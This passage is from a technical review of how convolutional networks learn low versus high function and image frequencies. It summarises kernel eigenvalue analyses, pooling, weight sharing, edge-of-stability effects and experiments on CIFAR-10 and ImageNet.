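The eigenvalue of $\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$ comes mainly from the term $t_1t_2$ in $K$, and that of $\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_3$ from the term $t_1t_3$. The first layer averages pixels 1 and 2 and squares the result, which contributes $1/16$ to the coefficient of $t_1t_2$. The square in the second layer contributes another $1/64$, for a total of $5/64$. Pixels 1 and 3 are combined only in the second layer, so the coefficient of $t_1t_3$ is $1/64$. Higher-order terms such as $t_1^3t_2$ add a little more to the adjacent pair's eigenvalue. The ratio of the two eigenvalues is then 6.25 to 1, so gradient descent on this kernel learns the function of the two adjacent pixels that many times as fast.

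Pixels 2 and 3 are also neighbours, but here they behave like a distant pair because no first-layer filter covers both. Geifman and colleagues avoided this by using overlapping filters. In their lower bound, the eigenvalue for a pair of pixels falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. It falls faster in a deep network with small filters than in a shallower one whose larger filters cover the same total area. Their 1,000-channel network needed fewer steps to fit functions of two adjacent pixels than functions of two pixels with one pixel between them.

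In that analysis, distance changes the eigenvalue by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that distance also changes the exponent in infinitely wide deep networks with non-overlapping filters and no pooling. If each input patch is a pair of numbers rescaled to length 1, and so amounts to a single angle, the eigenvalue for a high overall frequency $k$ falls as $k^{-(1+D)}$. Here $D$ is the number of patches in the smallest block that feeds a single hidden unit and contains everything the function depends on.

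A network might combine the eight patches of an image in pairs, then fours, then all eight. For a function of two patches in the same pair, $D = 2$, and doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by $2^3 = 8$. For a function of two patches in opposite halves of the image, $D = 8$ and the factor is $2^9 = 512$, the same as for a fully connected network. Cagnetta and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that Geifman and colleagues approximated the kernel by products over single pixels, which prevents distance from affecting the exponent.

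### A higher frequency learned first

Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, measured frequency and distance on the same scale. For infinitely wide networks with a large input dimension $d$, the time needed to learn a function grows as a power of $d$. The exponent is the sum of a frequency index, which grows with the function's polynomial degree, and a spatial index, which grows with the number of connections needed to join the relevant patches to the output.

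Xiao's main example was a four-layer convolutional network with 256 inputs in patches of four. The number of steps needed to learn a function is on the order of 256 raised to a power, and each degree and each connection adds ¼ to that power. A degree-5 function inside one patch gets $\frac{5}{4} + \frac{3}{4} = 2$. A degree-2 function that multiplies inputs from two distant patches gets $\frac{2}{4} + \frac{6}{4} = 2$, so the theory predicts that the two take about equally long to learn. For a fully connected network, the power is the degree, so the degree-5 function would take on the order of $256^5$ steps, about a trillion, and the degree-2 function about 65,000.

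Xiao tested this by training finite networks on a sum of eight such functions. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a batch of examples. The fully connected network, 2,048 units wide, learned only the functions of degree 1 and 2. The convolutional network, with 512 channels per layer, mostly followed the predicted order. It also learned the degree-5 local function, and learned it before the degree-2 long-range one. Xiao had not expected this and suspected an effect of stochastic gradient descent that the kernel theory leaves out. Even so, the network learned the higher-frequency function first because the lower-frequency one spanned the image. The inputs were random vectors, so it is unclear how often this happens with photographs.

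### Global average pooling and shared weights

Global average pooling removes some functions from the network's reach altogether. On a ring of four pixels, $\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$ and its three shifted copies are separate eigenfunctions if a fully connected layer follows the convolutions. With pooling, only their sum remains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2+\cos\theta_2\cos\theta_3+\cos\theta_3\cos\theta_4+\cos\theta_4\cos\theta_1\big)$$

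Geifman and colleagues proved that this sum has the same eigenvalue as the separate products had, so pooling doesn't change how fast the network learns the pattern. But the difference $\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2-\cos\theta_2\cos\theta_3$ now has eigenvalue zero, because telling the two terms apart would require knowing where the pattern is.

Xiao showed that pooling over $w$ positions cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of $w$, but doesn't change training time if data are plentiful. Results from finite networks trained on 327,680 examples were consistent with this. Networks with and without pooling learned the easier functions almost equally well, and the network with pooling did better on the hardest.

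In the theory of infinitely wide networks without pooling, convolution changes the order of learning through locality, meaning that each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. Sharing filter weights across positions has no effect because, as Xiao notes, a network with a separate filter at every position has the same kernel.

Weight sharing can matter more when the features change during training. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed small networks that learn to imitate a convolutional target and see each example only once. If the $P$ positions in the input are statistically independent, a network with a shared filter learns exactly $P$ times as fast as one with separate filters, because every example corrects the shared filter $P$ times. With a correlation of 0.5 between positions, the network with separate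 filters learned faster at the same learning rate. When they tuned each network's learning rate, separate filters were better for short training and shared ones for long training. Neighbouring parts of photographs are strongly correlated, so sharing probably speeds up learning there by less than a factor of $P$.

Locality separately reduced the number of examples needed. A network whose filter matched the target's size needed a number proportional to $D$, here the number of features at each position, while one with a larger filter needed about $D \log D$. Mori and Weber did not measure how learning speed depends on function frequency.

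### How much data local and global targets need

Eigenvalues also affect how well a network predicts on new inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out that test error falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a larger $\beta$ means faster improvement. For an image of 64 two-number patches and a target whose first derivative has finite average size, their proven bound gives $\beta \approx 0.40$ if the target depends on just two patches that the network combines first. Halving the bound on the error then takes about six times as much data. A fully connected kernel has $\beta \approx 0.03$ on the same target, so halving its bound takes billions of times as much data.

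A deep convolutional network adapts to the scale of the target without that scale being specified in advance, and it can still represent functions of the whole image. A network with a single convolutional layer and no further nonlinearity is slightly better on targets that depend on one patch at a time, but it can only represent sums of functions of single patches.

If the target combines all 64 patches without restriction, the advantage disappears and the convolutional network also has $\beta \approx 0.03$. A target that uses the whole image can still be easy to learn if it is a sum of local functions. A target built from the same hierarchy as the network can still be hard to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that no learning method can do better than $\beta = 3/64$ when the target is the output of an infinitely wide deep convolutional network with random weights. Deciding what a photograph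 shows usually requires combining distant parts of it, yet image classifiers learn to do this from realistic amounts of data. Labels of photographs must therefore have some further structure that this theory does not describe.

The proven bound applies to regression with an explicit penalty of optimal size. For training without a penalty, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed that $n$ examples let the kernel learn only the $n$ components with the largest eigenvalues. This heuristic gives a faster rate for the local target, $\beta \approx 0.68$, and again about 0.03 for the global one. It matched their simulations with up to 8,192 examples, including some with overlapping filters, but these used kernels, not trained networks. Deep convolutional kernels also distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes better than shallow or fully connected ones did. They came closest to testing a finite network when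 they removed pooling and overlapping filters from a small classifier, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 53%. They considered the two accuracies reasonably close, but the comparison does not test the predicted error rates.

### Regularisation from large steps

The kernel theory assumes very small steps. With large steps, gradient descent also cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. In the one-weight example with loss $(w-3)^2$, each step multiplies the error by $1-2\eta$, so the error grows if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 1. In general, the steps are stable only where the largest curvature of the loss is at most $2/\eta$. When networks are trained, this curvature often approaches the limit and then stays near it, a regime known as the edge of stability.

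In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked out what this limit implies for two-layer ReLU networks of finite width. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a boundary in its input space and inactive on the other. Stability limits the total size of the units' weights, but units that are active on many training patches count heavily towards that total, and units that respond to a single rare patch hardly count at all. The network can therefore memorise a wrong label while adding little to the total if some unit can isolate a patch that occurs in only one training image.

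In a fully connected network, the whole image acts as one patch. If images lie evenly on a high-dimensional sphere, a unit can easily isolate one of them, and the stability limit gives no useful guarantee. Small patches of the same images crowd together near the origin, where they are hard to isolate. For patches much smaller than the image, Liang and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap shrinks at least about as fast as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. This is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, but the rate does not worsen as images get larger. The guarantee depends on the patches, because if every training image with a nonzero label contains a full-length patch found nowhere else, some stable network fits arbitrary labels perfectly. The argument does not require weight sharing, so it also works with separate filters at each position.

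Patches of photographs seem to be favourable. In CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variance among 3 by 3 colour patches, which have 27 values each, while whole images need more than 100 directions. Liang and colleagues then trained two finite networks of the same width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using a step size of 0.2. Both reached the stability limit. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional one stopped near the noise level and had much lower excess error.

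Unlike spectral bias, this restraint limits the solutions at which gradient descent can remain without fixing the order in which it learns their parts. It also weakens as the steps get smaller, whereas the kernel's ordering persists even with infinitely small steps. Because the restraint depends on how many patches activate a unit, it may barely penalise a sharp change in the output around one rare patch. Liang and colleagues did not measure function frequency in the noisy-label experiment, so spectral bias may also have contributed to the convolutional network's advantage.

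There is some evidence that trained convolutional networks are smoother than locality and weight sharing alone would make them. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for how such networks restore degraded images that leaves out spectral bias. Averaging the formula's output over small random changes to the input, which removes high function frequencies, brought it closer to the output of trained networks on small pictures of faces.

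## Which image frequencies do convolutional networks rely on?

Convolutional image classifiers mostly rely on low and middle image frequencies (called "frequencies" in this section), largely because ordinary photographs contain more of them. Architecture also matters, but small filters push classifiers the other way, towards high frequencies. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports the preference for low and middle frequencies and finds that the spectrum of the training images mainly affects which frequencies a network learns first.

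### Sparse solutions in linear networks

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks without activation functions. The first $L-1$ of their $L$ layers are convolutional, with filters as wide as the input that wrap around its edges, and the last is fully connected with a single output. Such a network can only compute a weighted sum $\langle x, \beta\rangle$, where $\beta$ is a template with the same shape as the image $x$. A fully connected network without activation functions can compute the same sums, but gradient descent leads the two kinds of network to different templates.

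The reason is that convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency. The template's coefficient at frequency $k$, written $\hat\beta_k$, is therefore a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. The smallest weights that give a product of size $b$ have size $b^{1/L}$ in every layer, and their squares add up to $L\,b^{2/L}$. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that when a template can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent favours templates with a small value of

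$$\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}$$

among those that classify every training example with a fixed margin. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the template settles into a fixed direction. For a fully connected network, the corresponding penalty is the sum of squares $\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^2$ at every depth.

Depth changes the penalty for using several frequencies. A template with amplitude ½ at each of two frequencies has a penalty of 0.5 under the sum of squares, 1 in a two-layer convolutional network and 1.41 in a four-layer one. A template with amplitude 1 at a single frequency has a penalty of 1 in all three cases. Deeper networks are therefore more biased towards sparse templates, which use few frequencies.

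Sparse templates do not have to use low frequencies. Suppose two classes differ in overall brightness with strength 1 and in a checkerboard pattern with strength 2. (Each pattern has norm 1 and a single nonzero Fourier coefficient.) If the template gives them weights $b_0$ and $b_c$, it must satisfy $b_0 + 2b_c \ge 1$. A two-layer convolutional network minimises $|b_0| + |b_c|$, which gives $b_0 = 0$ and $b_c = 0.5$, so it uses only the checkerboard, the highest frequency an image can contain. If the strengths are swapped, it uses only the brightness. A fully connected network minimises $b_0^2 + b_c^2$ and uses both patterns in either case. With the original strengths, its weights are $b_0 = 0.2$ and $b_c = 0.4$.

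For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty, where no small change improves it to first order. In the example, a template that uses only the weaker pattern is also a stationary point, so a deep network might learn that template.

Gunasekar and colleagues did not analyse activation functions, and they expected filters narrower than the image to change the bias. There is some evidence of sparsity in networks closer to practical ones. *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022) found that a few frequencies, different for each class, determine a trained network's output. People could not recognise images reduced to those frequencies, but the network classified them as well as it did the originals.

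### How the dominant frequencies take over

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, worked out how training makes a filter sparse. Their network has one full-size filter, one fully connected layer and no activation functions, and it starts from small random weights. It learns broad distinctions between the classes before fine ones. While it is learning one distinction, the squared size $q_k$ of the filter's coefficient at frequency $k$ grows approximately as

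$$\frac{dq_k}{dt} = c\,q_k\,p_k\,(s-a)$$

Here $p_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in that distinction, $s$ is the strength of the distinction in the data, $a$ is how much of it the network has learned, and $c$ is a constant. Every coefficient stops growing when $a$ reaches $s$, so if the coefficient for one frequency grows quickly, the other frequencies contribute little.

If two frequencies have strengths 0.8 and 0.6 in the data and their coefficients start equal, the second squared coefficient grows only about 32,000-fold in the time the first grows a millionfold. This modest difference in strength therefore produces a roughly 32-fold difference between the filter's squared coefficients. The dominant frequency can be high or low.

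Pinson and colleagues then trained linear networks on drawings of geometric shapes and on photographs from four classes of CIFAR-10. On the photographs, a fully connected network began to overfit after about 18,000 samples. A convolutional network needed far more samples to learn the same distinctions, but it did not begin to overfit. They suggest this may be because it is restricted to dominant frequencies, in which case sparsity in image frequency would itself be an implicit regulariser. They also trained deep networks with ReLU and pooling on CIFAR-10. These learned the class distinctions in similar stages, but the experiment did not test whether they used only the dominant frequencies.

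Pinson and colleagues describe their result as "seemingly at odds" with spectral bias and leave the exact relationship to future work. Much of the conflict disappears when we distinguish how rapidly a learned function varies from the spatial frequencies in an image. Their network can only learn linear functions, so it cannot learn slowly varying functions first and rapidly varying ones later. They add that broad differences in shape mostly involve low image frequencies, so a network that learns broad distinctions first will often learn low image frequencies first.

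### Changing the training images

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, traced the usual low-frequency sensitivity to the spectrum of natural images. In photographs, power falls steadily as frequency rises. Godfrey and colleagues analysed linear networks trained with weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the simplest case, a single layer with squared loss, the penalty shrinks the weight on frequency $k$ by the factor

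$$\frac{\tau_k}{\lambda + \tau_k}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the variance of that frequency across the training images and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a frequency with variance 1 keeps 91% of its unpenalised weight, and a frequency with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. With $\lambda = 0$ nothing shrinks, so this argument concerns explicit regularisation.

The theory predicts that the same architecture should rely on different frequencies when trained on different images. To test this, Godfrey and colleagues trained convolutional networks with ReLU on CIFAR-10 and on a copy with the lowest quarter of the frequencies removed. They measured how strongly each network's output responded to a small change at each frequency. For VGG networks trained on ordinary images, the response generally fell as frequency rose. For those trained on the filtered images, it was U-shaped, with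 its lowest point near the cutoff.

The training images therefore matter, though the U shape only roughly matches the theory. The filtered images have most of their power in the middle frequencies and lack low ones, so the response should have peaked in the middle and been weak at low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues considered whether the low-frequency sensitivity was left over from before training. In many cases the untrained networks were less sensitive to low frequencies than the trained ones, which counts against that explanation. They suspected the activation functions, small filters and pooling instead, so architecture may favour low frequencies to some extent here.

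Godfrey and colleagues found that networks with ReLU and full-size filters followed the spectrum of their training images more closely when they had more layers or stronger weight decay. These trends did not hold in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. On larger photographs, removing the same number of low frequencies deleted only 0.13% of the spectrum and had a smaller effect. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also reports that networks trained without the lowest frequencies rely on higher ones instead.

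The training objective can reverse the preference. Contrastive learning, which needs no labels, trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Godfrey and colleagues trained convolutional networks this way on synthetic images with mostly low-frequency power, and found that the networks' sensitivity rose with frequency. They tentatively suggest that this objective rewards evenly spread features, so the network has to amplify the weak high frequencies.

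Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, derived a similar effect for a network with one convolutional layer. Spreading the features evenly favours frequencies with little power, but if the altered copies of each image contain added noise, those frequencies are the least reliable. The best compromise is then to respond mainly to middle frequencies. When they trained such networks on randomly cropped images, the filters became sine waves, as the theory predicts. With the more elaborate alterations common in practice, the filters became small local patterns.

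### Changing the architecture

The opposite experiment keeps the images fixed and changes the network. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) used it in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* to test their implicit Fourier regularisation hypothesis. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change chosen to make the network misclassify it. According to the hypothesis, small filters shared across all positions bias a network towards high-frequency features, so these changes also contain high frequencies.

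The argument combines the result of Gunasekar and colleagues with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis. A filter as wide as the image can respond to a single frequency, while a 3 by 3 filter responds to a broad range and a one-pixel filter responds equally to all frequencies. Small filters therefore prevent the network from concentrating on a few low frequencies. This explains a broad response better than a preference for high frequencies, since a 3 by 3 filter that averages its pixels still favours low ones.

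Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, with and without ReLU, and computed the spectrum of successful attacks on each. Attacks on networks with small shared filters contained the most high-frequency energy. Attacks on networks with full-size filters had sparser spectra than attacks on fully connected networks, consistent with the linear theory. Networks with small filters but separate weights at each position showed much less of the high-frequency effect, so locality alone does not account for it.

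They also planted a faint artificial pattern in every training and test image, with a different pattern for each class. A network that could pick up the pattern would score close to 100%. In one version, the pattern occupied only a low, middle or high band of frequencies, and they adjusted its strength to the power of the images in that band. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a planted pattern, these types of linear network scored between 35% and 41%.

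| Type of layer | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-size shared filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94% | 98% |

All four networks found the low-frequency pattern, but only the network with small shared filters reliably found the other patterns. The images were the same for every network, so this is good evidence that architecture affects which image frequencies a network can use. It doesn't show that small shared filters make a network ignore low frequencies.

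The effect also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency information, attacks on different architectures had similar spectra. Attacks on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use little or no convolution, were lower in frequency than attacks on a ResNet but still succeeded almost every time.

These results are compatible with those of Godfrey and colleagues. A classifier with small filters can respond more to low frequencies than to high ones because of the photographs it was trained on, and still respond more to high frequencies than a fully connected network trained on the same photographs.

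### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

High-frequency patterns can also help a network classify ordinary images correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. They show eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly when given either the original or only the high-frequency part, but incorrectly when given only the low-frequency part. They picked these images as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how common such cases are.

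Wang and colleagues argue that using patterns people cannot see is different from overfitting, because such a pattern may be present in both the training and test images of a class, in which case learning it improves test accuracy. However, someone can alter the pattern, and so the network's answer, without visibly changing the picture. When Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while its accuracy under one standard attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. Some of the loss on ordinary images may have occurred because they did not retrain the later layers to work with the smoothed filters.

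The same ResNet-18 nevertheless learned low frequencies first. After one pass through the training data, it classified about 40% of the training images correctly from the lowest frequencies alone (those within a radius of 4 in the Fourier transform, or about 5% of the total). When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, the network hardly learned to use those frequencies and needed about three times as many passes to fit its training data. Both runs used the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference. They concluded that the network learns low frequencies first with true labels because those frequencies predict the class better, and using them lowers the loss fastest.

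To check this, they trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images. A network trained on the lowest 5% of frequencies reached 62% test accuracy. One trained on everything except that 5% reached 20%, and higher cutoffs reduced accuracy to about chance. This comparison probably understates the value of high frequencies. The complete test images contain strong low-frequency components that were missing from the high-frequency training images, so the networks trained on those images may have failed because of the added components rather than because high frequencies carry no information.

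The choice of cutoff also matters, because a fixed radius can leave very different amounts of power on each side. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) criticise most earlier work for not dividing the spectrum rigorously, and instead divide it into bands according to their energy. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* reports that Abello, Hirata and Wang also found that low-frequency components generalise better.

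### Networks that output images

The evidence that the architecture itself has a bias towards low frequencies is stronger for convolutional networks that produce pictures instead of labels. The best-known example is the deep image prior, a restoration method that Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2018. It trains an initially untrained convolutional generator, with a fixed random input, to reproduce a single damaged picture. The output resembles a clean picture before it reproduces the noise, so stopping training early removes much of the noise. The method uses no other pictures, so the bias cannot come from a training set.

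Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, offer a mathematical account of how such a preference can arise. A decoder, in their sense, is a network whose layers never shrink the picture. Their analysis leaves out activation functions and treats the filter weights as random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, as early in training. In the single-channel case, a layer with $K$ by $K$ filters multiplies the expected power at each frequency by

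$$\mu^2 |R|^2 + K^2\sigma^2$$

where $|R|$ depends on the frequency. It equals $K^2$ at frequency zero and is generally smaller at high frequencies.

For 3 by 3 filters with $\mu = \sigma = 0.1$, the layer multiplies the power by 0.90 at frequency zero, where $|R| = 9$, and by 0.10 at the checkerboard frequency, where $|R| = 1$. Power at frequency zero grows relative to power at the checkerboard frequency by a factor of 9 after one layer and about 59,000 after five. If the mean weight is exactly zero, the layer multiplies the power at both frequencies by 0.09. The bias towards low frequencies here therefore comes from the nonzero mean weight, not from convolution itself.

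Tang and colleagues also proved that padding the edges of a picture with zeros strengthens low frequencies. Upsampling, which enlarges a picture by inserting zeros between its pixels, repeats strong low-frequency signals at regular intervals across the spectrum, including at higher frequencies. In their experiments with ReLU networks, a decoder trained to reconstruct photographs produced low frequencies before higher ones.

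This evidence does not carry over directly to classifiers or policies. A generator's loss compares two pictures pixel by pixel, so an error in a strong low-frequency component raises the loss more than an equally large relative error in a faint texture. A classifier or policy outputs a few scores or action probabilities, and it can give a faint texture a large weight if the texture predicts the right answer. Tang and colleagues say that their findings are hard to extend to image classification because they did not analyse max pooling.

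The effect of filter size depends on the task. Smaller filters strengthened low frequencies in Tang and colleagues' decoders, whereas smaller shared filters increased the use of high frequencies in Ortega Caro and colleagues' classifiers.

The deep image prior is also weak evidence about function frequency, because it trains the network on one fixed input and so cannot show how quickly the output would change between inputs.

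### What image frequency can say about the learned function

A network can learn low image frequencies first without any spectral bias. One example is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with squared loss on images whose frequencies vary independently. Its error in each component shrinks at a rate proportional to that component's variance in the data, as Godfrey and colleagues note for linear regression. If a low frequency has variance 1 and a high one has variance 0.01, the classifier learns the low one 100 times as fast. Both parts of what it learns are linear functions, so neither oscillates as the input changes. Rescaling the images so that every frequency has the same variance would remove this order, although the classifier would still be linear.

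The training curves of Wang and colleagues therefore can't establish the hypothesis's first premise, that convolutional networks fit low function frequencies first. The high-frequency attacks that Ortega Caro and colleagues found don't refute it either, because a function can vary slowly and still depend on fine texture, as the checkerboard score does.

Image frequency bears more directly on which changes to a picture will affect a network's output. If the output does not depend on fine texture, changing only the texture cannot change a classifier's label or a policy's action. But a network that does not use fine texture can still memorise its training images. The ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained on only the lowest 5% of image frequencies reached 97% accuracy on those training images.

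## Does learning low frequencies first make image classifiers generalise?

Convolutional image classifiers learn low function frequencies first, but the evidence that this makes them generalise is weak. The outputs of more accurate classifiers tend to vary slowly among images of one class and quickly between classes, rather than slowly everywhere. Networks can also learn low frequencies first and still do badly on new data. In this section, "frequency" means function frequency unless stated otherwise.

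The hypothesis is still current. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper, calls spectral bias a "partial explanation" of why deep networks generalise well on natural data, since such data have most of their energy in low frequencies. That is true of the image frequencies in photographs, but we can't infer from it how quickly the correct label changes from one photograph to the next.

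### Adding a wave to the labels

Computing a classifier's full Fourier transform requires its output on a dense grid of images. For CIFAR-10, even a grid with two values per axis would contain $2^{3072}$ images, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used two indirect tests.

One of them extends the noisy-label experiment of Rahaman and colleagues from two classes to many. It uses label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. If $y$ is the original label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the new label for image $X$ is

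$$\bar y = \big(1-S(X)\big)\,y + \frac{S(X)}{M}, \qquad S(X) = \alpha\Big(1+\sin\big(2\pi f(\lVert X\rVert - m)\big)\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $\lVert X\rVert$ is again the image's length, $m$ is the average length in the dataset and $f$ is the function frequency. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the wave and is at most 0.5. With ten classes and $S = 0.5$, the correct class gets a probability of 0.55 and every other class gets 0.05.

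Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested whether a network had learned the wave by computing its loss on validation images against both the original and the smoothed labels. The original-label loss minus the smoothed-label loss dips at about the point where the network begins to fit the wave. They compared networks by the minimum of this difference during training, and a higher minimum meant that the network fitted the wave more readily.

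They trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: two Wide-ResNets, three Shake-Shake networks and a PyramidNet. All six showed spectral bias, fitting slow enough waves almost at once and never fitting fast enough ones in 250 passes through the training data. Both Wide-ResNets and the narrowest Shake-Shake network failed to fit even the wave with $f = 0.04$, which repeats every 25 units of length. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55 after the usual rescaling of pixel values, so this wave goes through only a few cycles across the whole dataset.

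This is good evidence for the hypothesis's first premise, because it concerns convolutional networks, real photographs and a range of function frequencies. It is weaker evidence that the trained network lacks high frequencies. The test measures the wave on validation images, so it can't distinguish a network that did not learn a high-frequency wave from one that memorised the smoothed label of each training image.

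The comparison between narrow and wide networks is evidence against the idea that a stronger spectral bias always improves generalisation. Within each family, wider networks fitted a wave of frequency 0.039 more readily, so their bias was weaker, but they were more accurate on test images when trained on the ordinary labels. Accuracy rose with width from 89.4% to 90.2% for the two Wide-ResNets, and from 92.2% to 93.5% and 93.6% for the three Shake-Shake networks. Width changes other things too, so this doesn't show that the bias is harmful.

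Stronger weight decay delayed the learning of high frequencies in all six networks, so an explicit penalty can cause some of the delay that one might otherwise attribute to gradient descent.

In a variant of the test, the wave depended on how strongly an image contained a particular sine pattern instead of on the image's length. With the function frequency fixed at 0.038, the networks learned the wave most easily when the pattern had a low but nonzero image frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including convolution itself and the prevalence of low image frequencies in photographs, which means the training images cover those directions more densely. Their experiment does not separate these causes.

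### Along the line between two images

Adding a wave changes the training data, so this method cannot show how the data themselves affect the learned function. The other test works on a network that has already finished training. It blends two validation images,

$$X_\lambda = (1-\lambda)X_0 + \lambda X_1,$$

and runs the network on evenly spaced blends as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, usually 50 to 100 images per path. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each class probability along the path, averaged the magnitudes over the classes, and computed the fraction that lay above a frequency of 0.05. That threshold corresponds to one cycle every 20 images. A probability that drifts gently from one end to the other has little above it, while one that goes up and down every ten images has a frequency of 0.1 and counts as high.

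The CIFAR-10 measurement used 2,000 paths between images of the same class and 9,000 between images of different classes. In a check of the method on label functions with added waves of known frequency, the measured fraction rose with the wave's frequency.

The method is coarse, as the paper acknowledges. It sorts frequencies into only two groups and measures them only along straight lines between pairs of images. Halfway along such a line, the input is two photographs blended together, which is unlike any image the network will process in use.

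### Smooth within a class, abrupt between classes

As training went on, all six CIFAR-10 networks became lower-frequency along paths within a class and higher-frequency along paths between classes. The more accurate architectures also had a larger separation between the two. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then improved accuracy in other ways and saw the separation grow each time:

- More training images lowered the frequency within classes and slightly raised it between them.
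- Three kinds of augmentation, which alters training images to get more variety from them, had a similar effect. RandAugment and AutoAugment change an image's geometry and lighting, and Mixup blends pairs of images. RandAugment improved accuracy most and Mixup least, and the separation followed the same order.
- In self-distillation, they trained a "teacher" with weight decay and early stopping, then trained a "student" of the same architecture on the teacher's predictions. The student was more accurate than the teacher and lower-frequency within classes. They conjecture that the teacher smooths the labels in the way that an audio engineer filters out high frequencies before sampling a sound.

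Mixup's strength parameter sets how far each image moves towards its partner. Values between roughly 0.1 and 0.4 tended to increase the separation, but stronger Mixup reduced both the separation and the accuracy, and could make the function higher-frequency within a class. Mixup is a special case because it trains the network on the same kind of blended images that the test uses.

These results contradict the general rule that lower frequency is better. Along a path of images from a photograph of a cat to one of a truck, a low-frequency network's probability for "cat" would fall evenly from 1 to 0. The accurate CIFAR-10 networks were more like a network whose probability stays near 1 for most of the path and then drops within a few images, which requires much more high-frequency content. Suppressing high frequencies everywhere would make the network smoother within each class, which seems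 to go with accuracy, but it would also blur the boundaries between classes.

The results do not establish that smoothness within a class *causes* accuracy. Some of the trend may simply follow from accuracy. If a network misclassifies one end of a within-class path, its prediction has to change somewhere along the path. About 20% of within-class paths have at least one misclassified end at 89.4% accuracy, compared with about 8% at 95.8%. Mistakes can have the opposite effect between classes, because a network that gives both images the same label doesn't need to change its prediction along the path. Unless the measurement excludes paths with misclassified ends, the gap between within-class and between-class paths should widen with accuracy even if nothing else about the function changes. It is unclear how much of the trend this explains.

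### A less regular pattern on ImageNet

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues repeated the path test on ten networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were purely convolutional ResNets, two were CoAtNets, which combine convolution with transformer attention layers, and five were vision transformers. Their accuracies ranged from 64.3% to 81.7%.

In all ten networks, the gap between the frequency along paths within classes and along paths between classes grew during training. The frequency within classes sometimes fell in the ResNets but rose in the CoAtNets, though more slowly than the frequency between classes. One CoAtNet tied for the highest accuracy of the ten, so a network can generalise well while becoming less smooth within classes.

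One reason may be that images within an ImageNet class vary more than those within a CIFAR-10 class. This was tested using an existing score for how typical each training image is of its class. ResNet-50 and most of the other networks had higher frequencies in classes with more diverse images, but the CoAtNets showed no clear relation. The best function may need to vary more within a class that contains very different images, and the right amount of smoothness would then differ from class to class.

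### Starting from a high-frequency function

One way to test whether the order of learning causes good generalisation is to keep gradient descent but change the function that the network computes before training, as Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) did in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*.

Their simplest experiment trained a fully connected ReLU network on points sampled from $\sin(\pi x)$ at intervals of 1. Starting from ordinary random weights, the network learned $\sin(\pi x)$, the lowest-frequency wave through the points. They then trained a second network on $\sin(10\pi x)$ before training it on the same points. It added the low-frequency wave to the high-frequency one it had already learned, so its output oscillated between the points.

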